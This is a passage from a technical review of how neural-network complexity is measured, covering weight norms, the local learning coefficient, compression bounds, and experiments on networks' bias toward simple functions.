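We can scale down one layer and scale up the next by the same factor without changing the network's outputs. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes 9x for positive x, and the norm of its weights is √18, about 4.2. Weights of 1 and 9 compute the same function with a norm of √82, about 9.1, and weights of 0.01 and 900 compute it with a norm of about 900.

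One way to remove the effect of rescaling is to score a function by the smallest norm with which the architecture can compute it. In this example, the smallest norm is √18, because two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. The score still depends on the architecture, since a chain of three weights can compute 9x with a norm of about 3.6. The score is also harder to obtain, because training with weight decay may stop before it reaches the smallest norm.

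### The local learning coefficient

Unlike the norm, which describes a single setting of the weights, the local learning coefficient describes how far the weights can move from that setting before the loss (the error that training minimises) rises noticeably. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

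Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Let w\* be a setting of the weights at which the loss L, averaged over the whole data distribution, has a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. As ε gets small,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, has a smaller effect on the volume, and c is a constant. When m is 1, halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to locate the good weights. When λ is low, the volume of good weights shrinks slowly as the tolerance is tightened.

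Two losses with two weights each show how this works. Suppose both weights lie between −1 and 1.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

The loss w₁²w₂² is below ε when the product of the two weights is smaller in size than δ = √ε. In the quarter where both weights are positive, every value of w₂ satisfies this if w₁ is below δ, which contributes an area of δ. If w₁ is above δ, w₂ can go up to δ/w₁, and integrating over w₁ gives an area of δ ln(1/δ). The four quarters together have an area of 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

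| Loss | Shape of the good region | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | Cross | 1.32 | 0.22 | ½ |

Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the cross only about sixfold. The cross comes from a loss like w₁²w₂², which arises when a chain of two weights computes w₁w₂x and the right answer is always 0. If either weight is zero, the loss is zero whatever the other weight is. When the loss rises like a bowl in every direction, a network with d weights has λ = d/2. Redundant weights bring λ below that, so counting parameters overstates a network's complexity.

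### What the coefficient predicts for a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner starts with some probability on every setting of the weights and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the data. After n examples, the probability of the region around w\* is proportional to e^(−F), where F, the free energy of the region, is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here L is the average loss at w\* on the n examples, and the logarithm is natural. The formula expresses a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose region A has λ = 1 and region B has λ = ½. If both fit equally well, B becomes more probable by a factor of about √n, which is 100 after 10,000 examples. If B's loss is higher by 0.001 per example, then after 1,000 examples B's advantage from its smaller λ is ½ ln 1,000 ≈ 3.5 and its penalty from the higher loss is 1, so B is still more probable. After 10,000 examples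 the advantage is 4.6 and the penalty is 10, so A is more probable. These figures ignore constant factors, which could considerably change the number of examples at which A overtakes B.

That matters because the formula is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorem but argues that the error with finite data could be very large, perhaps even exponential in something like the number of parameters, because neural networks have so many dimensions. Networks are also trained by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Lau and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also tends to find solutions with low coefficients, but say that only the Bayesian case has a rigorous proof.

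### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead disturb a trained network and see how much its loss rises:

1. Start at the trained weights w\*.
2. At each step, move the weights slightly towards lower loss on a small batch of data, pull them slightly back towards w\*, and add random noise.
3. Record the loss along the way and take the average.
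4. Subtract the loss at w\* and multiply by n/log n.

A bowl-shaped loss shows why the multiplication gives the right number. If we ignore the pull towards w\*, the random walk visits each setting of the weights with a frequency proportional to e^(−nβL), where L is the loss at that setting and β is 1/log n. If the loss in one direction is kw², its average under these frequencies is 1/(2nβ) for any positive k. Multiplying by nβ gives ½ for each weight, so d weights give d/2, which is the correct value for this loss.

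Furman and Lau compared the method's estimates of the coefficient with known values in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, and found close agreement for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The true values are unknown for deep nonlinear networks, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates only between networks that differ in one respect. When they trained an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated coefficient fell and accuracy on new images rose, even though the training loss was close to zero in most cases.

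The estimates are less reliable for large language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the theoretically justified value of β is too small for stable estimates on the models it studies, and that changing β changes the result. The theorems that justify this kind of sampling also assume conditions that some networks do not meet.

### The link to compression

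Urdshals and colleagues connect the coefficient λ to description length by proving that there is a two-part code whose total length exceeds that of the best possible code by about λ log n, where n is the number of examples. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the architecture can represent their true distribution exactly. The code gives short descriptions to solutions that occupy a large volume of weight space, so the architecture, which the sender and receiver share, determines which solutions count as simple.

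This doesn't yet say how far an ordinary method such as rounding can compress a network. For that, they give a less formal argument. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h puts each setting in a cell of volume h^d. If the whole cell has to fit among the good weights, its volume can't exceed V(ε), which is roughly ε^λ. The number of bits needed per weight is then about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

With λ = d/2 and a tolerance of 1/1,024, each weight needs about five bits. If λ is ten times smaller, each weight needs about half a bit on average. This estimate can fail because a cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside a long, narrow valley.

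They tested the prediction on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved at many stages of training. For each copy, they looked for the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98). Simplifying the weight matrices by factorising them gave a looser relationship in the same direction.

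The fit is less impressive than it looks, because almost anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with compressibility in this way. The estimated coefficient rises through most of training, and Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted the number of levels against the training step. A harder test would compare networks of the same size and at the same stage of training but with different coefficients.

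The coefficient also appears to conflict with block decomposition. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report that the estimated K of the weights falls as models learn, while the coefficient rises for most of the Pythia models. These were different models, but the two measures could also move in opposite directions for a single network. Random starting weights have a high K because they form a long string with no pattern. Yet it takes little information to find weights that perform about as badly, because nearly any random setting will do. Whether learning makes a network simpler can therefore depend on the measure.

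### Which changes leave the scores alone

Unlike the weight norm, the learning coefficient stays the same when we describe the weights in new coordinates, provided the change is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Lau and colleagues show that such a change multiplies every small volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so the constant c may change but the exponent λ can't. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network is a change of this kind. When Furman and Lau varied the scaling factor over eight orders of magnitude, the estimated coefficient stayed the same, within sampling error. However, they had to adjust the step sizes by hand to match the rescaling, which would not be possible for a network whose scaling was unknown.

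Changing a network's parameters in a way that we can't smoothly undo can change λ. Suppose a one-weight network computes wx and the right answer is always 0. The loss is proportional to w², so λ = ½. If we build the network to compute u²x instead, the loss is proportional to u⁴ and λ = ¼. The architecture has changed λ even though both networks have learned the zero function. The data can change λ too. A weight attached to a pixel that is black in every image has no effect on the loss, but it affects the loss once some images have a bright pixel there.

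| Measure | What it scores | Choices it contains | Can it change while the function stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | The string of outputs | Rule for cutting phrases, order of inputs | No, once the order is fixed |
| Circuit or formula size | A function, or one particular circuit | Permitted gates | No, for the smallest circuit |
| Description length | The weights, with or without the errors on the data | Code, precision, architecture | Yes |
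| Block decomposition | A string of outputs or the weights | Format of the Turing machines, block size, rounding | Yes, when it scores weights |
| Weight norm | The weights | Type of norm, architecture | Yes, by rescaling |
| Local learning coefficient | The loss around one setting of the weights | Architecture, data distribution, loss | Yes, but not by a smooth, reversible change of coordinates |

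Two settings of one architecture's weights can compute the same function but have different local learning coefficients (λ). Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ = ¼ at the point where both weights are zero. The loss is also zero at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = ½, but near that point it grows in proportion to w₁², and λ = ½. The coefficient could therefore, in principle, distinguish two algorithms that give identical answers, which Lempel-Ziv complexity cannot do.

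### Does a function have a learning coefficient?

Skalse objects to using the coefficient to explain why networks generalize. Advocates of singular learning theory sometimes reason that training favours low coefficients, that low coefficients mean simple functions, and that simple functions generalize. Skalse rejects the second step, arguing that the same function may have a high coefficient in one architecture and a low one in another. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree four in a deliberately redundant way. He claims that this learner meets all the theory's assumptions but gives the lowest coefficient to a complicated polynomial, and so is biased towards the wrong answer.

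The first reply to his post doubted whether that particular polynomial really has the lowest coefficient, but granted that such learners exist. Lau and colleagues supply a cleaner one. Let f₁ be a simple function such as f₁(x) = x, let f₂ be a random look-up table, and let a network with a single weight w between 0 and 1 compute

w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

At w = 1 the network computes f₁, and at w = 0 it computes f₂. If f₁ is the right answer, the loss near w = 1 rises as the square of the distance, so λ = ½. If f₂ is the right answer, the loss near w = 0 rises only as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. The random table, f₂, therefore has a far lower learning coefficient than f₁, even though its K is far higher. Lau and colleagues accept that it would be circular to explain simplicity bias solely by a preference for low coefficients, and they credit Skalse with noticing this.

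Daniel Murfet, who worked on both the 2023 and the 2025 papers, answered Skalse by separating two questions. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but he agrees that it has no deep explanation of why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. He also called his own polynomial pathological and said that for neural networks a low coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity. The dispute is therefore more about whether anyone can prove that last claim than about the mathematics. Lau and colleagues see some hope in the idea that a network's weights act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but so far this is an intuition.

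Skalse is right that the coefficient isn't machine-independent, since the architecture plays the role that the universal machine plays for K. That dependence is less of a problem for predicting what networks learn, because different architectures may well learn different algorithms from the same data, and a score that ignored the architecture couldn't predict the difference. The coefficient is hard to use for prediction because it is defined for a particular setting of the weights, which researchers usually get by training. To predict whether a network will learn to add angles or to subtract 12, they would have to find weights that implement each method on that architecture, including any method that no run has produced, and estimate the coefficient for each method before counting how many runs learned it.

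## Do small weights imply a short program?

Weight decay would push ordinary training towards low Kolmogorov complexity (K) if the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function tracked the length of its shortest program. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a version of this relationship for looped transformers.

A transformer processes a sequence of symbols and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Each layer copies information between positions (a step called attention) and then transforms each list with a small network. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, while a looped one repeats the same layer, adding one position of memory each time, until one of its neurons signals a stop. With no limit on steps or memory, a looped transformer can run any program.

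Musat also assumes constant precision, meaning that every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum. Otherwise a single weight could hold unlimited information in its digits. The theorem is

(smallest sum of squared weights that computes f) / δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows without limit. In the simplest case the only possible weights are −1, 0 and 1, so the left side just counts the non-zero weights. For K = 1,000 bits, log₂ K is about 10, and the right side comes to about 100 non-zero weights, or a norm of about 10.

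### From weights to a program and back

The first half of the proof turns any looped transformer into a program. Suppose the network has N non-zero weights.

1. Delete every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weight. Such a neuron never carries a signal, so the function stays the same, and only about N neurons remain.
2. Record how many non-zero incoming weights each neuron has. This takes a number of bits proportional to N.
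3. For each non-zero weight, record which neuron it comes from, which takes log₂ N bits.
4. Record the values of the weights, at a few bits each.
5. Add a fixed program that can simulate any looped transformer from such a list.

The result has N log₂ N bits plus a smaller amount proportional to N. The shortest program for f can't be longer than this, so N must be at least about K/log₂ K.

The second half stores a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. A 4 × 4 grid with three non-zero entries has 560 possible patterns, so three non-zero weights can record about 9 bits. In a larger and emptier grid, each non-zero weight has more possible positions and so records more bits. For a program of n bits, Musat chooses the grid so that each non-zero weight records nearly log₂ n bits, so storing the program takes about n/log₂ n non-zero weights. Two counters then read the grid one entry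 at a time, and a fixed circuit runs the recovered program. Reading a grid of width b takes at most 11b + 10 extra weights, which become negligible relative to the stored program as n grows.

The two halves have the same leading term, and the theorem holds whichever universal machine defines K, because the effect of switching between any fixed pair of machines shrinks towards zero as K grows. Suppose two machines differ by a 300-bit interpreter. At K = 1,000 bits, the extra 300 bits raise the leading term from 100 weights to 126. At a million bits, they raise it from 50,172 to 50,186.

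### What happens at 1,000 bits

For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover small tasks. Musat's formula for the width of the grid gives 11 at n = 1,000, but a grid of 121 entries can't hold 1,000 bits. The formula can only work above about 65,000 bits. A better choice of grid helps, but then the reader needs more weights than the stored program. With Musat's count of the reader's weights, the grid that needs the fewest weights in total for 1,000 bits is about 38 × 38, with some 270 weights to store the program and 430 to read it.

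| Program length | Leading term | Grid and reader, with the best grid width |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 100 weights | About 700 weights |
| 1 million bits | 50,000 | About 160,000 |
| 1 billion bits | 33 million | About 76 million |

These totals leave out the circuit that runs the program. Its size doesn't depend on the program, but Musat gives no figure for it. The lower bound is just as loose at this scale. If the simulator in step 5 takes more than 1,000 bits, the argument doesn't exclude a network with only a few weights.

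Clock addition takes 64 bits in Python, far below this range, and even a clock with a million hours takes only about 20 bits more.

The theorem also can't rank functions whose complexities are close. If one function always needs 50 more bits than another, the ratio of their complexities tends to 1 as both grow, so a result about ratios can't distinguish them. This makes the theorem weaker than the invariance theorem, which limits the difference in bits.

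### Global optima and random weights

Musat notes that the theorem covers only looped networks with constant-precision weights, and that it concerns the best possible weights, not whether training finds them. The paper is a preprint, and Musat reports using language models extensively to construct the proofs and checking their output. The central counting argument is short enough to check by hand.

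A further result applies when training minimises the errors on the data, in bits, plus λ times the sum of squared weights. As the tasks become more complex, the ratio of the global minimum's total description length (K plus errors) to the best possible total tends to 1. When δ = 1, λ must be about log₂ of that best total, so choosing λ requires an estimate of the total in advance. The result also doesn't guarantee that the minimum is the simplest function that fits. An excess of 1% on a million bits is 10,000 bits, or a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in probability under the universal prior.

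Musat's Proposition 14 shows why it is difficult to reproduce the universal prior directly by drawing a looped network's weights at random. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of getting a norm below any fixed value falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output, because an output requires a neuron with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight leading to the output. For a network with a million weights, 100 of them non-zero on average, the proof gives at most a 2% chance that it ever outputs a symbol or stops.

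Halving a function's probability for each extra non-zero weight doesn't work either. The number of functions that need N such weights grows faster than any fixed number to the power N, so the probabilities would add up to infinity. Musat leaves open whether distributions of the first kind, where the norm is large, could favour short programs in some other way.

### Circuits and formulas

Most networks have a fixed number of layers, so circuit size is a more natural comparison than program length. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies ResNets, in which each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers instead of replacing it. The functions these networks compute have real-valued outputs, so a binary circuit can only approximate them. Jacot considers the case where the number of gates needed grows as ε^(−γ) as the permitted error ε shrinks.

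Jacot proves that when γ is above 2, the functions with a given growth rate form a set that is convex up to a constant factor, so an average of any number of them is about as easy to approximate as the functions themselves. We can approximate an average of many functions by averaging a random sample of them, and quadrupling the sample size halves the sampling error. If each function needs more than four times as many gates for every halving of the error, sampling increases the number of gates by only a constant factor. Convexity is attractive because a convex problem has no local minima for an optimiser to get stuck in.

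Jacot multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly that weight affects the output, then adds up the results to get a total, R. A rough argument suggests that we can delete all but about R²/ε² connections while changing the output by only ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this leaves about 10,000 connections, however large the network was. The rigorous proof uses the same idea but needs a more complicated version of R. A ResNet can also imitate a circuit by replacing AND with a minimum and OR with a maximum.

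Translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates in the worst case, so minimising R only guarantees a circuit whose gate count is at most about the square of the smallest possible. For addition on the 12-hour clock, a circuit that adds and then subtracts 12 when needed takes about 50 gates, and one that stores the whole table takes fewer than 400. The guarantee would allow about 2,500 gates, so it does not rule out the table. Jacot suspects that the worst case is rare. R also differs from the quantity that weight decay reduces, because weight decay does not account for how much each weight matters. A proof that gradient descent reaches the minimum of R is left to future work.

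According to Musat, *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a two-layer network's weights can take only three values, its complexity is equivalent to the size of a formula in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula is an OR of clauses, and each clause is an AND of inputs or negated inputs. Parity is very complex by this measure. With four inputs it needs eight clauses, one for each combination of inputs with an odd number of 1s, and with 20 inputs it needs 524,288. Parity has a very short program, so the order of simplicity for two-layer networks can be nearly the opposite of the order given by K.

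### A penalty designed to measure description length

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) replace weight decay with a penalty based on program length. They construct a transformer whose fixed weights simulate a universal machine and whose adjustable prompt holds a program, and the penalty is the length of that program in bits. As the number of layers and the memory grow, the minimum number of bits needed to encode the model and its errors comes within an additive constant of the minimum for any two-part code. This is tighter than a bound on the ratio between the two minimums, but the constant still depends on the choice of universal machine and matters when the dataset is small.

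A penalty built around one machine would be awkward to use in training. The same kind of guarantee has therefore been proved for a smoother penalty, in which groups of weights share a mixture of bell curves. Weights that cluster around a few values have short descriptions, and weights that don't affect the output need not add anything to the penalty.

They tested this penalty on parity, training transformers on strings of 0s and 1s and then testing them on longer strings. They also used a compiler to set the weights of one network. Its weights took about 870 bits to encode, and it was right on every string, including the longer ones. Training with the penalty from a random start produced weights that took about 2.8 million bits to encode. That network was also right on all the training strings, but it was right on only 60.4% of the longer ones, little better than the 56.4% from ordinary training.

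The penalty thus favoured the right solution by a factor of more than 3,000, but training still missed it. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues found a possible cause, which was that the mixture collapsed into a single bell curve, so a better optimiser might succeed. Still, the failure is direct evidence that a theorem about the lowest possible score can be a poor predictor of what a training run finds.

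### Volume in place of norm

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, asks how much of the space of weights a solution occupies. He considers a Bayesian learner that starts with equal probability on all weight settings within a box. For any setting w\* in the box, any tolerance ε and any number N of examples, he proves that

expected total error of the learner ≤ expected total error of w\* + C + Nε,

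with everything measured in bits. Here C is −log₂ of the share of the box whose predictions match those of w\* to within ε on every possible input. If that share is 2⁻³⁰⁰, then over 10,000 examples with ε = 0.001 the learner loses at most 310 bits more than w\*. The local learning coefficient also comes from a volume, but there the match only has to hold on average over the training distribution. Bushnaq's stricter condition lets his bound cover out-of-distribution inputs, and he doesn't need the examples to be independent.

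This is the bound for Solomonoff induction, with volume in place of a program's starting weight, so Sterkenburg's objection that the proof doesn't depend on simplicity also applies here.

Connecting the bound with K requires showing that C is at most K plus a constant. This is easy for programs. If a machine reads a tape of 1,000 random bits and a program uses only the first 100, the other 900 can take any value, so a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all tapes run that program. Bushnaq tried to show the same for transformers that write out intermediate steps, by storing a program in some of the weights and letting the rest vary. But the unused weights must not disturb the computation, whatever their values, and he could not ensure this without multiplying K by a factor greater than 1. If that factor were 2, ten extra bits of program would reduce the guaranteed fraction by a factor of about a million instead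 of about a thousand.

He therefore leaves the claim as a conjecture and thinks it is probably false for architectures in general. It may hold for architectures that can simulate a computer, or those may need some further property too. He expects something like the converse to be true, that a mixture of programs predicts about as well as any network the programs can simulate, but he hasn't proved that either.

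### Functions and algorithms

Most of these results concern only the function a network computes. Musat's theorem takes the smallest norm over all networks that compute f, whatever steps they use, and Bushnaq's volume includes every weight setting that gives nearly the same predictions. If networks that add angles filled 90% of that volume and networks that subtract 12 filled the rest, swapping the shares would not change C.

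The first half of Musat's proof is more informative, because it applies to each network separately. It constructs a program that simulates the network step by step, so a network with few non-zero weights must use an algorithm with a short description. For example, describing a looped transformer with 1,000 non-zero weights of minimal size takes about 10,000 bits for the weights' addresses, plus a few thousand for the rest of the weight list and the simulator, so the network can't be storing a million answers one by one. In this sense, small weights imply a short program, and they can rule out memorisation on a large enough task.

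Even a nearly minimal weight norm doesn't determine which of two short algorithms a network uses. The network in the second half of the proof is an interpreter with a program stored in its weights. That program could subtract 12 or add angles. If the two programs have about the same length, the two networks have about the same norm. Training may never produce such networks, but the claim only requires that they exist.

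Jacot's measure might distinguish between them, because it also depends on how smoothly the intermediate steps vary. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs very few gates, but its ResNet norm is infinite because it isn't continuous. Subtracting 12 when needed involves such a jump between sums of 11 and 12, while the cosine of an angle changes gradually. The measure could therefore be lower for the angles, but the clock uses only whole numbers, so a network can spread the jump over the gap between 11 and 12, which may add little to the norm.

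## Do neural networks favour functions with short descriptions?

Theorems about the smallest possible weights don't show what function a typical setting of the weights computes. One way to find out is to draw the weights at random many times and count how often each function results. If nearly all the settings that fit the data compute simple functions, training could arrive at a simple function without any special mechanism for finding one.

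### Random networks with seven binary inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran this experiment on a very small network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination. That gives 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded the function each time.

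If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. When ranked from most to least common, they closely followed the formula

P(function of rank r) = 1 / (128 · ln 2 · r) ≈ 1 / (89r).

The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1%, and the thousandth most common about 0.001%. Valle Pérez and colleagues extend the formula to all 2¹²⁸ functions and estimate that their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities far below one in ten billion.

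They also compared each function's frequency with its Lempel-Ziv complexity, using 100 million draws. All the common functions had low complexity. Frequency was also related to the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, and to two measures of how readily the output changes when an input changes. Drawing the weights from a different distribution barely changed the curve.

### Why complex outputs are improbable

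A network's architecture can be seen as a map from weights to functions. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a limit on how often any computable map of this general kind produces a given output x from random inputs.

1. Write a program that runs the map on every possible input and records the share of inputs that give each output. This share is P(x). (For a network, the weights must have finite precision, so that there are finitely many settings.)
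2. Give every output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more common outputs. A standard code uses about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits for x.
3. The program and the codeword together describe x completely, so K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) plus a constant c, which is roughly the length of the program.
4. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c).

For example, an output that comes up once in 1,000 draws has a codeword of about 11 bits, so it can't be much more complex than the map itself. The map has to be simple because the constant c includes its description, and a complicated map could have complicated outputs built into it. Dingle and colleagues show this with two maps based on 32 × 32 matrices. In both, fewer than 0.1% of the outputs account for more than half of the inputs. The common outputs are simple when the matrix has a short description, but not when its entries are random.

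They replace K with a computable estimate K̃, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and write the limit as

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. Dingle and colleagues estimate a from the number of possible outputs, and either set b to zero or fit it to a small sample. With these values, the formula works well for maps as different as RNA folding and a model of plant growth.

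The derivation probably doesn't cover the seven-input network. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the network's map from weights to functions is simple because a short procedure can read the weights, fill in the network and evaluate it on every input. The length of this procedure grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs n, while a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. The argument is good for large n, but when n is 7, a typical function takes only 128 bits, or 16 characters of code, which is too short to describe a neural network in any ordinary programming language. The theorem therefore adds little to the experimental evidence that this network favours simple functions.

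### Simple functions can be rare

The formula limits only how common complex functions can be, so simple functions can still be rare. Under the universal prior, simple functions can't be very rare, but nothing guarantees that a function with a short program also occupies a large share of a network's weight settings. Bushnaq conjectured essentially that it does, but could not prove it.

A perceptron, a single neuron that applies a threshold to the weighted sum of its inputs, is an extreme case because it cannot compute parity, even though parity has a very short program. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* goes through all 2²⁴ (about 17 million) settings of a seven-input perceptron that stores each weight and its constant in three bits, and none of them computes parity.

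The limit also holds when there is no bias. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the limit would only imply that no function needs more than about 128 bits plus c, which is true anyway. *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map* (Hamzi and Dingle, 2024) gives an example of a very simple map without the bias. The map repeatedly replaces a number x with μx(1 − x), and each result is recorded as 1 if it is at least one half and 0 otherwise. When μ is close to 4, random starting numbers don't favour simple strings of 0s and 1s.

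Dingle and colleagues expect most random draws to give an output whose probability is fairly close to the limit, at least on a logarithmic scale. Simple functions that lie far below the limit should therefore account for little of the total probability. This helps predict what a typical draw looks like, but not how common a particular simple function is.

### How strong the bias is on images

A preference for simple functions helps a network generalize only if the right answers are simple in the same sense. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on image collections, dividing the classes in each into two groups. They estimated the probability P that a random network gives the correct label to all m = 10,000 training images. A theorem from learning theory relates P to the expected error ε, on new images, of a learner that keeps drawing random networks until one fits the training data:

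−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where δ is the chance that the training images are so unrepresentative that the bound fails. For a convolutional network (a standard design for images), the bound on the error was 13.4% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 48.5% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Networks trained in the ordinary way had errors of 2.3% and 32.0%.

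These bounds imply that P is roughly 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for the digits and 2⁻⁹⁵⁰⁰ for the photographs, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ if every label were decided by a fair coin toss. A code based on random networks would therefore compress the digit labels about fivefold but shorten the photograph labels by only about 5%. The bias matches the digits far better than the photographs, and it seems to explain less of what networks learn from the photographs.

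### Training compared with random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary training finds each function about as often as Bayesian sampling would, their term for drawing random weights until the network fits the training data. If the two sets of frequencies agree, the preference for some functions over others comes mostly from the architecture and was there before training.

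In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it on 10,000 images, stopped as soon as it labelled all of them correctly, and recorded its labels for 100 other images. They repeated this a million times, starting from new random weights each time. They treated each string of 100 labels as one function. All 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, about 10³⁰, are consistent with the training data.

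The researchers could not do Bayesian sampling directly, because a random network almost never fits 10,000 images. Instead, they relied on the fact that as a random network's hidden layers become infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of images follow a joint bell curve, known as a Gaussian process. One formula gives the correlations between outputs, and another adjusts the curve to fit the training labels. They drew from the adjusted curve a million times to get the Bayesian frequencies.

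The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for nearly all of the results from each. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each method's results. The table compares these results with those from a second experiment, in which Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels.

| | Correct training labels | 20% of labels randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 100 | 50 |
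| Share of Bayesian samples whose function training also found | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Share of training runs whose function Bayesian sampling also found | 97.70% | 24.3% |
| Average error, Bayesian sampling | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Average error, training | 1.88% | 13.4% |

With correct labels, the frequencies also correlated well for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, a text-reading network trained on film reviews, and networks trained on a small set of radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. The same was true for four common variants of gradient descent (Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop). The correlation was weaker where the Bayesian calculation needed a further approximation.

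This is strong evidence that ordinary training doesn't pick functions in a completely different way from random sampling. But the match between hundreds of functions mostly reflects a match between the error rates on 100 test images. Mingard and colleagues found that these rates vary a lot and that errors on different images are nearly independent, so multiplying the rates for individual images gives a good estimate of how often a whole string of labels appears. Two quite different learners would therefore also agree closely if they struggled with the same few untidy digits.

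The agreement is also too loose to predict the outcomes of a small set of runs. Individual probabilities typically agree to within a factor of ten. That is very close for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude, but it corresponds to more than three bits of complexity. If Bayesian sampling gave two solutions equal probability, training could still find one of them ten times as often as the other.

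The agreement is weaker when the labels are randomised. Training still found nearly all the functions that Bayesian sampling favoured, but about three-quarters of the runs ended at functions that Bayesian sampling never produced. Mingard and colleagues explain this by the volume of weight settings that compute each function. If one function has a vastly larger volume than the others, training is likely to end there whatever the details of the method, but those details matter when the volumes are more equal. This suggests that volume will be least reliable as a predictor when several candidate solutions are about equally simple, which is also when we most need a good one.

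Even with correct labels, the training settings had some effect. When Mingard and colleagues used Adam and raised the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) from 32 to 512, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size lowered it to 2.14%. The Bayesian prediction also depends on how widely the random weights are set to vary. In an earlier comparison on the seven-input task, Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement for one spread of weights and a much weaker correlation for a narrower spread.

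### Weakening the bias

The experiments so far show that networks favour simple functions and that they generalize well, but a third property could cause both. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the strength of the bias towards simple functions. It uses ten-layer networks whose neurons apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. When the random starting weights are large enough, these networks enter a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Random networks in this regime have a weaker bias, whereas larger weights barely change the bias of ReLU networks.

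The networks trained on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and were tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks that started with large weights made many more test errors than networks that started with small ones. The most common solutions found by the large-weight networks were usually more complex than the target, while those found by the small-weight networks were usually simpler. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets, where a preference for simplicity helps little.

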